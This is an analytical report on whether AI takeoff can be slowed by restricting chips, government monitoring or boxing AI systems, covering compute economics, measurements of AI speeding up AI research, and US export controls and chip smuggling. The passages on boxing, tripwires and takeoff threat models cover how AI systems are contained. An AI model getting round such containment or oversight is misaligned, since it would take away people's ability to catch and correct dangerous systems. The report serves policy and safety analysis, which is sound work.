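# Slowing AI takeoff: how effective hardware restriction, government monitoring and AI boxing could be

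## What takeoff is and where each measure acts on it

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far above it. It might last weeks, years or decades. A short takeoff worries people most because it would leave little time to notice that a system behaves badly, work out why and correct it before a much stronger system replaces it. People have discussed three kinds of measure to slow takeoff for more than a decade: restricting the computing hardware that AI development needs, having governments watch developers and stop them if necessary, and confining AI systems so that they cannot act freely on the outside world, known as boxing. One objection to all three is that they stop only the developers who are willing to be stopped.

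### The loop

A modern AI system is a model, a very large set of numbers that a program uses to produce output. In training, a computer adjusts these numbers over and over until the output is good. Inference is running the finished model, for example to answer a question or write software. Both use compute, or computing power, which in practice means specialised chips in data centres. Engineers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication. Researchers also keep finding methods that reach the same ability with fewer operations, which is called algorithmic progress. If a new method halves the FLOP needed for a given ability, a developer gains as much as it would from doubling its chips. Forecasters therefore multiply the amount of compute by the efficiency of the algorithms to get "effective compute".

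Development goes round in a circle. Researchers think of a change to the method and test it by training small models with and without it, which takes chips. The changes that help go into a large training run, which takes a great many more chips, and a better model comes out. The developer then sets copies of that model to work on the next round, writing code, running experiments and reading the results. While the models contribute little, the circle turns at the speed of the human staff. As they contribute more, each turn yields a better researcher for the next one. This is recursive self-improvement. Anthropic, in *When AI builds itself*, connects the full version with systems that can build their own successors entirely. (Anthropic is the company that makes the Claude models.)

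AI speeds up only part of the feedback loop. Linch (2026) points out in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research* that AI adds research work without directly adding chips or data, that researchers use up the easiest ideas first, and that every experiment draws on the same limited stock of computing power. To double the overall pace, AI has to make the research work much more than twice as fast.

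The loop can also seem harmless for a long time. Suppose AI does its share of the research almost instantly, so that only the human share takes time. Cutting the human share from all of the research to half then doubles the speed at most, which is noticeable but not alarming. Cutting it from half to 1% multiplies the speed by another fifty. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015), an early survey of the field, warned that modest early speedups could be falsely reassuring in this way. It gives the last step as a factor of ninety-nine, which doesn't follow from Amdahl's law, the rule it uses for comparison, but the warning still holds.

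### Where the measures act

Hardware restriction limits the chips available at several points in the circle: the experiments, the large training run, and the copies of the model that do research. A developer with fewer chips can do less at each point. The restriction affects algorithmic progress only indirectly. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) argues that governments can restrain access to compute far more easily than research into methods, and that any compute that escapes the restraint becomes more potent as methods improve. If better methods halved the FLOP needed every year, then after three years 10,000 smuggled chips could do work that would have taken 80,000 at the start, provided their owner had the new methods too.

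Monitoring can slow takeoff by helping governments enforce rules. A legal limit on the size of training runs, or an order to halt one, does little if nobody can detect a breach until the model exists. Without such rules, a government could know the location of every advanced chip in the world and still not delay any model.

Boxing applies to a model that already exists and limits what it can do outside a few supervised channels. Davidson (2023), in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, distinguishes capabilities takeoff, which is how fast AI's abilities improve, from impact takeoff, which is how fast its effects on the world grow. Boxing mainly slows impact takeoff. It slows capabilities takeoff only if a developer boxes a model so tightly that it can no longer help with AI research, which is the use a developer in a hurry would be least inclined to give up.

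### What counts as effective

It's hard to assess a claim that some measure would "slow AI" without knowing who would slow down, when and by how much.

Months are a natural unit for measuring delay. If a rule halves a developer's pace for a year, the developer ends the year six months behind where it would have been. But a month of delay holds back twice as much progress once research runs at twice its old speed.

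The value of a slowdown depends more on how capable models are at the time than on the date. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, thinks that slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling strong ones, but that an extra year or two just before models reach critical levels could be very valuable. That seems right for technical research, but governments can also use earlier time, since a treaty or a register of chips takes a long time to set up however weak the models are.

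Developers also differ in how willing they are to slow down. A willing developer does so when a government asks or because its own staff are worried. A competitive developer slows down only if its rivals do. An evasive one hides its work, moves it abroad or arranges it to fall just under the legal limit. A state may run its own project or shelter a company, putting the work beyond the reach of other countries' laws. An organisation can move between these groups as the stakes rise.

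A measure that binds only willing developers can still be worth having, but its value depends on how far behind the others are. Suppose a measure delays the leading developers by two years and has no effect on an evasive one. If the evader is three years behind, the world gets the full two-year delay. If the evader is six months behind, the world gets only six months, and the least cautious developer then takes the lead.

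Delaying the start of takeoff also differs from lengthening it. In an invented example, takeoff would begin in January 2028 and last a year if nothing were done. A restriction on chips might move the start to January 2029, while compulsory waiting periods between models might keep the start the same and stretch takeoff to two years. Far-superhuman systems arrive in January 2030 under both policies, but with the waiting periods researchers spend the added year with near-human systems available to study. A late start can also make takeoff shorter, because chips and methods may pile up unused during a restriction (an "overhang") and all come into use when it ends. If takeoff then took four months instead of twelve, the year-long restriction would have delayed the end by only four months, and the dangerous part would go by three times as fast.

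### The early surveys

Both the measures and the doubts about them go back a decade or more. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known treatment in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). The model of takeoff in it, according to *Superintelligence 6*, a summary of the relevant chapter, is a single fraction:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard it is to make the system smarter with that effort. Takeoff speeds up if AI adds to the effort faster than the remaining problems get harder. Bostrom called a takeoff slow if it took decades or centuries, moderate if it took months or years, and fast if it took minutes to days. No regulator can respond within days, so only restraints already in place could help in a fast takeoff. This is partly why Bostrom's book discusses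 boxing and tripwires at such length. Tripwires are automatic checks that shut a system down at signs of danger.

Sotala and Yampolskiy covered a wider range of proposals and gave a verdict on each. On hardware, they reported Anthony Berglas's suggestion to outlaw more powerful processors and destroy existing ones, though Berglas had since told them he no longer thought this could work. They also cited Gwern Branwen's observation that progress in chips depends on a few expensive factories, which governments could easily regulate and nobody could build in secret. They judged that giving up AI, including by limiting hardware, was not viable, because they knew of no general-purpose technology that humanity had renounced for good. They supported regulation, mostly because an arms race looked worse, but warned that a single country's refusal to cooperate might lead to catastrophe. They recommended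 confinement, with some caution, as a first line of defence. They found a consensus that outside constraints might gain time with less advanced systems but would be useless against truly superintelligent ones.

One premise of that survey is now outdated. Sotala and Yampolskiy repeated the view that advanced AI would need much less infrastructure than nuclear weapons and so be much harder to detect, though they allowed that the investment might reveal a project. In 2026 Carlsmith described frontier AI (the most capable models of the day) as relying on large amounts of compute from a very specific supply chain. That makes Branwen's point about factories look stronger than the survey's dismissal of hardware limits.

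### How long takeoff might last

Bostrom gave no probabilities for his categories. Davidson supplied some in 2023, in work for the foundation Open Philanthropy. He defined takeoff as the time from AI that could readily automate 20% of the world's cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to AI that could readily automate all of them. Actual automation could lag behind this measure, since companies may take years to adopt what is already possible.

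His best guess was that full automation needs 10,000 times more effective compute than 20% automation. He expected effective compute to grow more than fivefold a year between those two points, and possibly a hundredfold. Steady fivefold growth would close the gap in just under six years, and hundredfold growth would close it in two. He expected some of this growth to come from AI helping with AI research. He guessed that automating 20% of the cognitive tasks in AI research would speed up its progress by a factor of about 1.3, and automating 40% by about 1.8. In his simulations, this feedback shortened takeoff by a factor of about 2.5.

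The table gives his probabilities, all assuming that fully capable AI arrives by 2100. The middle column defines the start and end of takeoff by tasks in AI research instead of tasks in the whole economy. The last column assumes that training fully capable AI with 2020 methods would take about 10^31 FLOP, whereas his median estimate was 10^36.

| Takeoff shorter than | Whole economy | AI research only | Whole economy, lower training requirement |
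|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 10% | not given | not given |
| 1 year | 25% | 10% | 40% |
| 3 years | 50% | 30% | 70% |
| 10 years | 80% | 70% | 90% |

Davidson called these numbers "not robust", and the 10,000-fold gap behind them is uncertain. He thought the gap could be as small as tenfold, based on a comparison of human and chimpanzee brains, or far larger, because computers are much better at some tasks than others. The period he estimated also ends at about human level, where takeoff as defined here begins. He guessed that going from there to superintelligence would take less than a year unless people chose to go slower.

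### How far AI had sped up research by late 2026

Davidson had to guess at the feedback, but by the autumn of 2026 outsiders had begun to measure it. The evaluation group METR spent eleven weeks studying internal data at Anthropic and interviewing about fifteen of its employees. It concluded that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, the baseline reported in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Growth in training compute did not explain the change. METR tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the acceleration and saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration within a year.

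The factor of two is uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers. And in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so readers cannot retrace the reasoning. It still seems safe to conclude that AI is speeding up AI R&D, and the estimated factor is close to what Davidson tentatively assumed for 40% automation, though he was not measuring quite the same thing.

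Anthropic's safety policy treats such a doubling as a warning threshold if AI plausibly caused it. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, interprets METR's findings as showing that Anthropic had already crossed this threshold. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study.

In September OpenAI announced an automated "research intern" that could, under human direction, do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), people still set the priorities and decide which results to pursue, and the target for an automated researcher is March 2028. The agents were less reliable without help. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports, from OpenAI's November figures, that they completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours and failed 75% of complex coding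 tasks involving inference.

Forecasts of when the loop will close differ. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark put the chance that an AI model fully trains its successor by the end of 2028 at over 60%. Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. Naam's *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) is sceptical. If either Clark's forecast or the naive extrapolation is about right, a restriction that takes several years to have an effect will come too late to delay the start of takeoff and could at best slow the rest of it.

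## How much less compute slows AI progress

A developer that loses 90% of its chips may slow down by less than 90%, because it keeps its staff, its existing models and the methods it has already learned, and it can use its remaining chips to look for new methods. How much a restriction slows takeoff therefore depends on how far better software can make up for missing hardware, and on how much hardware is needed to improve the software.

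### Compute multiplied by software

More compute and better algorithms have both contributed heavily to recent AI progress. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the compute used to train the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, and algorithmic efficiency two- to sixfold a year. Effective compute, the product of the two, has therefore grown ten- to thirtyfold a year.

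Software progress needs chips too, for the experiments. Economists who model this usually start from a law that Charles Jones proposed in 1995 for technology in general. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply it to AI. The pace of improvement rises with the effort that goes into research and falls as researchers use up the easy discoveries. In a simple form:

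growth rate of software = research effort / S^b

S is software quality, measured by how much compute the methods save. The exponent b sets how quickly discoveries get harder. If b is 1, a team that doubles the quality of its software will then improve it at half the former rate, unless the team or its equipment grows.

Past growth gives a rough estimate of b. Cunningham and colleagues assume, from earlier estimates, that software efficiency and research effort have both tripled every year. On that assumption, software efficiency grew at a steady rate while research effort kept rising, so rising difficulty must have cancelled the whole increase in effort, and b is 1. Other estimates put software progress as high as tenfold a year, which would make b about 0.5. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include researchers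 at OpenAI and Anthropic, reports figures for three subfields of AI that correspond to values of b between about 0.5 and 0.8.

### A tenfold cut

Suppose one of two equally advanced developers loses 90% of its chips, with the same proportional cut to experiments, training and running AI researchers. Neither developer gets more chips afterwards. The restricted developer takes N times as long as the other to reach the same higher level of capability. Two effects make up N.

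With a tenth of the compute, the restricted developer can run fewer experiments. Its research effort falls, though perhaps by less than ten times, because its staff can choose each experiment more carefully. The effort falls by a factor of 10^a, where a is the elasticity of research effort to compute. It falls tenfold if a = 1, by a factor of about 3.2 (the square root of ten) if a = 0.5, and not at all if a = 0.

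It also needs better software than its rival to reach the same capability, because it has less compute for the software to multiply. Its training runs at a tenth of the speed but for N times as long, so by the time it catches up it has spent N/10 as much training compute. Its software then has to be 10/N times better. The extra improvements are harder to find than the ones before them, which slows research by a further factor of (10/N)^b. Putting the two together:

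N = 10^a × (10/N)^b, and so N = 10^((a + b)/(1 + b))

With a = 0.5 and b = 1, N is 10^0.75, or about 5.6, so progress that would have taken one year takes about 5.6 years. The lost experiments account for a factor of 3.2 and the extra software for a factor of 1.8.

| Elasticity of research effort to compute (a) | b = 0.5 | b = 1 | b = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.2 | 3.2 | 4.6 |
| 0.3 | 3.4 | 4.5 | 5.8 |
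| 0.5 | 4.6 | 5.6 | 6.8 |
| 0.7 | 6.3 | 7.1 | 7.9 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The estimates of b above fall in the first two columns. The top row shows that even if researchers needed no chips to make discoveries, a tenfold cut in compute would still slow progress by a factor of two or three, because the developer would have to replace the missing training compute with software it hadn't yet invented.

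The elasticity a probably rises during takeoff. While people do the research, having fewer chips limits only their experiments. Once AI systems do the research, having fewer chips also means having fewer researchers. This change is under way. Cunningham and colleagues cite a July 2026 statement by OpenAI that the share of its research compute spent on running coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months. The same cut in chips should therefore slow a developer more in the middle of takeoff than it would have in 2023.

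The formula's simplifications mostly understate the slowdown. Immediately after a cut, progress falls by the full factor of ten, and it recovers towards the figures in the table only as new software accumulates. The formula also treats training as one long run that a developer keeps extending, but some improvements require a fresh start, which takes a developer with few chips much longer. It could overstate the slowdown by assuming that a stays the same across the whole tenfold range, which nobody has tested.

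A freeze on chips restricts a developer much less than a cut does, at least at first. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. After just under two years of a freeze, a developer that would otherwise have kept pace with this growth has a tenth of the chips it would have had. If takeoff lasts only one year and the freeze begins on the first day, the developer still has almost a third of the chips it would have had by the end.

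### What past discoveries needed

The value of a is hard to determine from theory. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examines the question more directly, by looking up how much compute past discoveries used. Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, listed 36 innovations in pre-training (the first and largest stage of training) used in two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. For each innovation, Barnett added up the FLOP used in the original paper's experiments and worked out the speed of the hardware.

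Many of the 36 innovations used very little compute. The paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, used about 4 × 10^19 FLOP and a single machine with eight chips. Nine of the innovations used negligible compute because they only reorganised a calculation whose result researchers already knew. Some of these nine still needed a lot of hardware for a short time. For example, ZeRO, a technique for spreading training over many chips, required the capacity of about fifty H100s.

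Barnett then asked which of the innovations researchers could have made under a cap. Limiting a researcher's total operations to the amount used to train GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, would have ruled out only about half of the innovations, and so would limiting a researcher's hardware to eight H100s. Frontier developers use thousands of times as much, so a cap has to be far below their normal scale to block most discoveries of this kind. Barnett concludes that neither caps nor export controls on chips are likely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically on their own.

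The compute needed to develop innovations is rising. Excluding innovations that used negligible FLOP, the number of operations needed grew about 2.5-fold a year, and the hardware capacity needed grew 2.1-fold a year. If those trends hold until 2028, the median innovation will take 10^24 FLOP and about 1,000 H100s. Barnett thinks caps at that level may slow progress, and they would be ten to a hundred times below what frontier training used in 2025.

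Published papers usually leave out the failed attempts that came before a successful experiment, and they seldom include the larger tests that a company runs before it uses a method in an expensive training run. Barnett's list also omits everything that closed companies keep secret, and everything after pre-training. Because of these omissions, caps could be more effective than the counts suggest. But researchers under a cap would use less compute by running smaller experiments and stopping unpromising ones early.

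Counting innovations also gives a minor adjustment the same weight as the transformer, so half of the innovations could easily account for a tenth or nine tenths of the benefit. An innovation may also be worth less to a developer with few chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite research in which algorithms improved efficiency by a factor of 2.5 a year for models at frontier scale but only 1.5 a year for small ones.

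Barnett's evidence bears only on the first of the two factors in the calculation above. It suggests that a may be low, at least for discoveries that get published in papers. Someone who finds a better method still needs chips to train a model with it, so a low value of a would put the slowdown near the top of the table.

### Task length and the growth of compute

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) is more encouraging for anyone who hopes to slow AI by limiting compute. It uses METR's time horizon, the length of the software tasks that an AI system completes half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. The time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, while compute also grew at a steady exponential rate.

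Their model is a version of the one above with one strong assumption added, that research labour, human or artificial, can be left out. The time horizon depends on effective compute, and algorithms improve through experiments. If that's right, and if both trends have been steady, growth in the time horizon must be proportional to growth in compute. Halving the growth rate of compute would then make the time horizon double every fourteen months instead of every seven, and progress would become very slow if compute stopped growing altogether.

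They tested one part of this on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models. Each family contains models of several sizes trained with much the same methods, so comparing models within a family isolates the effect of compute. On logarithmic scales, time horizon rose with training compute in nearly a straight line over about four orders of magnitude, and a single slope for all 30 data points explained 91% of the variation within the groups. They estimate that ten times the training compute makes the time horizon nearly three times as long. The line bent slightly at the top, but part of the bend disappeared when they accounted for the larger models having too little training data for their size.

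The forecast uses OpenAI's projections of its spending on compute, in which growth slows from about 2028. AI that completes month-long tasks with 50% reliability then arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the same milestone is delayed by seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them happens in the slow period. If the slight bend in the line is real, the delays are longer, with week-long tasks at 50% reliability coming seven years late instead of two.

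These delays are large, and they would come from a slowdown in compute growth that nobody has to impose. But they depend heavily on the assumption about labour, which Whitfill and colleagues say rules out AI accelerating its own software on fixed hardware. They also tested a version in which human staff count. With earlier estimates for OpenAI, which give labour about two thirds of the weight in research and compute one third, halving compute growth cuts the growth of the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. (The same weights would put *a* at about a third, and the slowdown from a tenfold cut at roughly 4.6.) But human staff numbers grow slowly, and AI staff numbers may grow much faster. METR found in October 2026 that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in pace, which growth in training compute didn't explain. This fits poorly with a model in which compute drives all progress.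 Chan and colleagues mention extrapolations of recent trends in which AI automates months-long research projects by mid-2028.

### Whether AI labour can replace chips

How much less compute slows AI progress depends largely on whether a developer with plenty of AI researchers but few chips for experiments can still make fast progress. Compute and labour are substitutes if more thinking can replace experiments. They are complements if every idea needs a large experiment to test it, in which case extra researchers mostly wait for compute. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. Values above 1 mean the inputs are substitutes, values below 1 mean they are complements, and at 0 they only work in fixed proportions, like cars and drivers.

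*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) was the first attempt to estimate how easily frontier AI companies can substitute between compute and researchers. It uses data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, with 27 observations that each cover one company in one year. Over that time, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' salaries. If companies responded by buying much more compute per employee, that suggests they could use one in place of the other.

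Whitfill and Wu got opposite results depending on how they measured compute. When they counted it in raw operations, the elasticity was 2.58, so compute and labour looked like strong substitutes. When they counted it in experiments near the size of the largest training run, the elasticity was −0.10, which is impossible in theory but not statistically different from zero. Training runs had grown so much that each such experiment became more expensive relative to salaries, even as chips got cheaper.

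Both numbers are fragile. The first falls to 0.89, just on the side of complements, when Whitfill and Wu calculate compute prices differently. The second assumes that research used a third as much compute as training at every company in every year. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI instead used 90% of its R&D compute in 2024 for experiments and 10% for final training runs. A wrong ratio would not affect the second estimate if it stayed constant, but Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the estimate could be badly off if the ratio changed over the decade. Both of them also co-wrote the later paper with Cunningham, which describes their earlier findings as inconclusive.

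In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought, Davidson argued that research labour can substitute for compute. If the two are complements, there is a ceiling on how fast software can improve with a fixed stock of chips, however many AI researchers there are. The ceiling is about six times today's speed if both inputs have equal weight and the elasticity of substitution is about 0.7, an estimate for labour and capital in American manufacturing. It rises to 32 times at an elasticity of 0.83 and about a thousand times at 0.91. At 1 or above, there is no ceiling.

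Davidson thinks a ceiling below ten times is implausible. Unlimited superhuman researchers could design better experiments, run them at a smaller scale, abandon the bad ones early and optimise every piece of code. Most of these have no equivalent in a factory. The manufacturing estimates also come from cases in which the ratio of labour to capital changed about twofold, while takeoff could change it by many orders of magnitude. Those estimates cover only the effect of adding workers, whereas AI researchers would also get smarter and faster.

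Davidson also argues that a fixed stock of chips doesn't limit a developer to a fixed number of experiments, because better algorithms allow more experiments on the same hardware. A sceptic can reply that only experiments near frontier size count, and that the number of those doesn't go up. Davidson answers that training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute over the decade before 2025, so the world could run fewer near-frontier experiments, yet algorithms kept improving. This is a good reply, but research staffs also grew over those years, and progress might not have held up without the larger runs that did take place. Davidson gave a 10–40% chance that effective compute could rise 100,000-fold in under a year with no new hardware. Forethought's companion study, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, estimated that fully automating research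 would initially bring progress to 2 to 32 times its 2020–2024 pace, with a median of 8.

So the argument depends on whether lessons from small experiments carry over to large models. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, also treats this as the central question. Chan and colleagues find the evidence mixed. If experiments have to grow in proportion to frontier training runs, the limited data suggest that AI can't set off an explosion through software alone. But researchers can already predict some results from very small runs, and more research might extend the range of results they can predict this way.

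Experiments in 2026 began to show how well AI systems use scarce compute. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) describes a benchmark in which a model chooses experiments for eight research problems and interprets the results, while a separate coding agent runs the experiments on one H100. Each attempt is limited to 40 hours of chip time. The best model, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, matched the best human expert on each problem with 2.3 times less compute on average (margin of error 1.15 to 4.37). This advantage had doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of the final results rose much more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months with no sign of acceleration.

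Better research judgement can therefore save compute, at least on problems where feedback is quick and one chip is enough. Jaffe and Sherburn also entered their trend into AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which forecasts when AI will automate coding and reach superintelligence. This raised the estimated chance that improving research judgement would be enough for runaway progress from 51% to 88%, and moved the median date for superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028. The calculation assumes that judgement on small, tidy problems improves as fast as judgement at the frontier, which is largely what is in dispute.

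Some AI research agents have been limited more by their skill than by compute. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) describes a test in which OpenAI's Codex agent repeated eight research projects on eight H100s instead of slower chips. The average score that an automated reviewer gave its papers fell slightly, from 4.51 to 4.26. The faster chips didn't help because the agent designed poor experiments on either machine. A chip restriction would hardly have slowed that agent, but chips are more likely to limit agents as they improve.

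### What the answer means for restriction

With a tenfold cut in compute, substitution between labour and compute matters less than the intensity of the debate about it suggests. The table below assumes human researchers, whose number stays the same after the cut, with b = 1 and equal weight on labour and compute before the cut.

| Elasticity of substitution | Research effort falls by | Progress slows by |
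|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 10 | 10 |
| 0.7 (manufacturing) | 4.2 | 6.4 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 5.6 |
| 2.58 (Whitfill and Wu, raw compute) | 2.2 | 4.7 |

The length of takeoff without a restriction varies far more than the factor by which a restriction slows it. Suppose that labour can't replace compute and that bottlenecks would stretch takeoff to three years even with no restriction. At an elasticity of 0.7, a tenfold cut in compute turns those three years into nineteen. Now suppose that labour replaces compute easily and that takeoff would last three months. The same cut slows it 4.7 times, to fourteen months. The factor could climb back towards ten because AI researchers lose their own chips too, but takeoff would still last only two and a half years. A restriction therefore adds much less time to a dangerously fast takeoff than to one that compute bottlenecks had already made slow.

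The effect of freezing the stock of chips depends even more on how much AI speeds up research. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that AI would keep accelerating its own progress on fixed hardware if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score from many benchmarks, made research at least 15% more productive. Only a cut in the existing stock would then hold progress back. Below that threshold, progress would gradually fade. They roughly estimate the figure since early 2025 at 9% and expect it to rise, though the 9% relies on a fourfold speed-up reported by Anthropic's engineers, which they think is too high.

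Better judgement of the kind that Jaffe and Sherburn measured doesn't in itself help a restricted developer catch up. If a new model makes every hour of chip time worth 2.3 hours, it does so for the unrestricted rival too, so a developer with a tenth of the rival's chips still has a tenth of its effective compute. But like better algorithms, better judgement undermines limits that stay at a fixed number of chips or FLOP, and it helps a developer that is evading the limits with a small stock of chips.

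The effect of a restriction also depends on which uses of compute it limits. If Whitfill and Wu are right that near-frontier experiments are the bottleneck, a restriction that shrinks experiments and final training runs in the same proportion would let a developer run as many near-frontier experiments as before, but with a smaller frontier. Limiting only the final runs would free chips for more of these experiments. To slow the discovery of new methods, a rule would have to limit research compute.

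## Keeping advanced chips from developers

A government can cut a developer's compute without the developer's consent if it can stop companies from supplying the chips. Very few companies are involved, and one stage of the supply chain has only one. The United States has used export controls in this way against Chinese developers since October 2022. These controls are the main real-world test of whether a hardware restriction can hold back a developer that doesn't want to slow down.

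### From ASML to the data centre

The American company Nvidia designs many AI chips and sends the designs to a foundry, a company that makes chips for others. For advanced chips, the foundry is usually TSMC in Taiwan. TSMC uses light to project circuit patterns onto silicon discs, a process called lithography. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines for it. Each machine is the size of a school bus, weighs 200 tons and costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, a set of first-draft proposals for halting AI. Even a technologically advanced country would probably need more than a decade to replicate this supply chain, according to the same proposals.

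After TSMC, the supply chain involves more companies, which assemble the chips, build them into servers and sell the servers to data centres, cloud companies and resellers around the world. AI chips are easy to tell apart from ordinary ones. An H100 cost about $30,000 in mid-2025 and needs the power supply and cooling of a data centre. A government could therefore restrict AI chips with little effect on chips for phones and laptops, even though some of the same factories make both kinds.

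Gwern Branwen, whom Sotala and Yampolskiy cited on chip factories, made the full case in the essay *Slowing Moore's Law*. The essay is mainly about delaying brain emulation (simulating a human brain on a computer), but its argument applies to any AI that needs a lot of hardware. A new chip factory cost about $1.5 billion in 1998 and $5 billion in 2010. By 2015 TSMC was planning one for $26 billion, roughly the inflation-adjusted cost of the Manhattan Project. Twenty manufacturers could make an older generation of chips, but only five could make the newest.

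Branwen argues that even if regulation scattered production among many small factories, their chips would be so much more expensive that progress would slow anyway, which is what the regulator wanted. A factory would be hard to hide because of its size and its demand for water and electricity. Terrorists could do little lasting damage to the industry, but a coalition of states could control it. Branwen concedes that expensive computing would hold back economic growth and that this leads to deaths, especially in poor countries.

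The essay also gives some evidence on overhang from the 2011 floods in Thailand, which hit a hub that made a quarter of the world's hard drives. Until then, the price of storage had halved every year. By March 2012 it was about two years behind that trend, and it never caught up. The industry was also merging into three companies, which weakened competition, so the floods explain only part of the delay. If chip production behaved the same way, a temporary limit would delay hardware permanently, although new methods could still accumulate in the meantime.

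Governments can intervene at any stage of the supply chain, but bans that work sooner require more companies to comply. Only one company has to obey a ban on selling lithography machines, but the ban leaves existing factories and chips in use, so it takes years to have much effect. A ban on selling finished chips works sooner, but every server maker, reseller and data centre that handles the chips has to obey it.

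### What the export controls restrict

The United States restricts exports of both chips and the machines that make them. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, issued the first rule on 7 October 2022. It covered advanced computing chips, equipment for making semiconductors, and sales for use in supercomputers, according to the bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the purpose of the controls as limiting the compute that Chinese companies can get for developing and running frontier models.

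US export policy has been inconsistent. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system, and four months later the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) opened a conditional route for selling some advanced chips to China. A seller could ship China at most half as many of a given chip as it shipped to customers in the United States, and had to ensure that the exports took no factory capacity away from American customers.

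The condition about factory capacity shows that the controls are not meant to slow takeoff as a whole. They redirect chips without reducing the total number. While AI companies are short of chips, a chip that doesn't go to China probably goes to an American data centre, where it speeds up research slightly. To slow every developer, governments would have to limit production at TSMC or ASML. Existing chips would keep running, so a limit on production, like the freeze described earlier, would restrict developers only gradually.

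The controls still matter for a slowdown, because the lead that developers willing to slow down have over the nearest unwilling one limits how much time they can gain. Chinese developers can narrow that lead in four ways despite the controls.

### Smuggling

In the simplest form of smuggling, a company in a third country buys servers legally and sends them on to China. Estimates of the scale vary widely. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), written for the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that the restricted Nvidia chips that ended up in China need more than 1.5 gigawatts of power to run. An AI chip uses a little over a kilowatt, so this is on the order of a million chips.

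The estimate rests partly on private data that readers can't check, but public trade statistics support some of it. China records 75 times more server imports from Taiwan, by value, than Taiwan records as exports to China. This gap is weak evidence on its own, because China counts imports by where they were made and Taiwan counts exports by where it ships them. A server that passes legally through Malaysia therefore adds to the gap. The prices are more convincing, because servers in the Malaysian and Indonesian trade averaged $350,000 to $450,000 each, far more than ordinary servers cost. The average rose sharply in 2026.

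Nanos and colleagues find at least $11 billion of suspicious trade in 2026. At $400,000 a server, with eight AI chips in each, that would be about 220,000 chips. They believe re-exports from the United States are an even larger source. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that Epoch AI estimated from trade data that $3 billion of chips were smuggled through Malaysia. That estimate covers only one route, so it doesn't contradict the larger one. Either amount is large enough to matter to a frontier developer.

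Nvidia had previously said it had no evidence of diversion to China, but on 3 December 2026 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," as quoted by Mollman (2026) in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*. NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) describes this as his first acknowledgement that advanced Nvidia chips had been smuggled to China. Huang blamed a "very complicated" supply chain, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026). He also said he believed that Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought was diverting them. Chips could still be smuggled if that is true, since a chip may change hands several times after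 Nvidia sells it.

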